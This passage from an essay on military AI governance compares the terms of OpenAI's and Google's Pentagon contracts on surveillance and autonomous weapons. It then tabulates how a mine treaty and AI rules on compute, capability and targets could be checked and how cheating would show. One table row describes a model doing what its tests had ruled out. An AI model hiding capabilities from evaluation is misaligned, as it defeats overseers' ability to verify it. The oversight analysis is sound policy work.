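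The contract's wording is looser than OpenAI's summary of it. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department can change its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, but the only dated rule in the published weapons clause is a directive about testing. An amendment of 2 March is firmer on surveillance. It bans deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with data the government has bought, which was one of Amodei's main worries. The remedy OpenAI mentions if the department breaks the terms is to end the contract.

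Google seems to have accepted less. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post cites a report, which Reuters could not verify, that Google's contract advises against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* describes a clause that denies the company any right to veto lawful operations. The Next Web adds that Google cannot monitor how its models are used on classified networks. If so, the limits in its contract are closer to a statement of preference than to a check.

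### The methods compared

The table compares the mine treaty with the three kinds of AI rule. It divides target-based rules by setting because the evidence differs so much from one setting to another.

| Rule | What to check | When | Who can check | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine treaty | Stockpiles, minefields and fuzes | Every year, and after an allegation | The government itself, other members and campaigners | Someone finds a new mine that no report lists |
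| Training compute | Chips, electricity use and data-centre records | Before and during training | The developer and cloud companies now, official inspectors if governments adopt the proposals | Power use or chips that the owner cannot explain |
| Capability | Test results | Before release and after major changes | The developer and any outside testers it admits | The model does something that its test results had ruled out |
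| Target: civil decisions | Software, logs and patterns in the results | Before sale, and after complaints | Regulators, researchers and affected people | Matched applications get different results |
| Target: guarded systems | Permissions and commands | Continuously | The operator, and a regulator with its own copy of the log | The operator's log and the supplier's log disagree |
| Target: weapons | Target profile, sealed logs and wreckage | At legal review, then mostly after an attack | The army itself, and outsiders if they get access | A captured weapon doesn't match the approved version, or strikes form a pattern |
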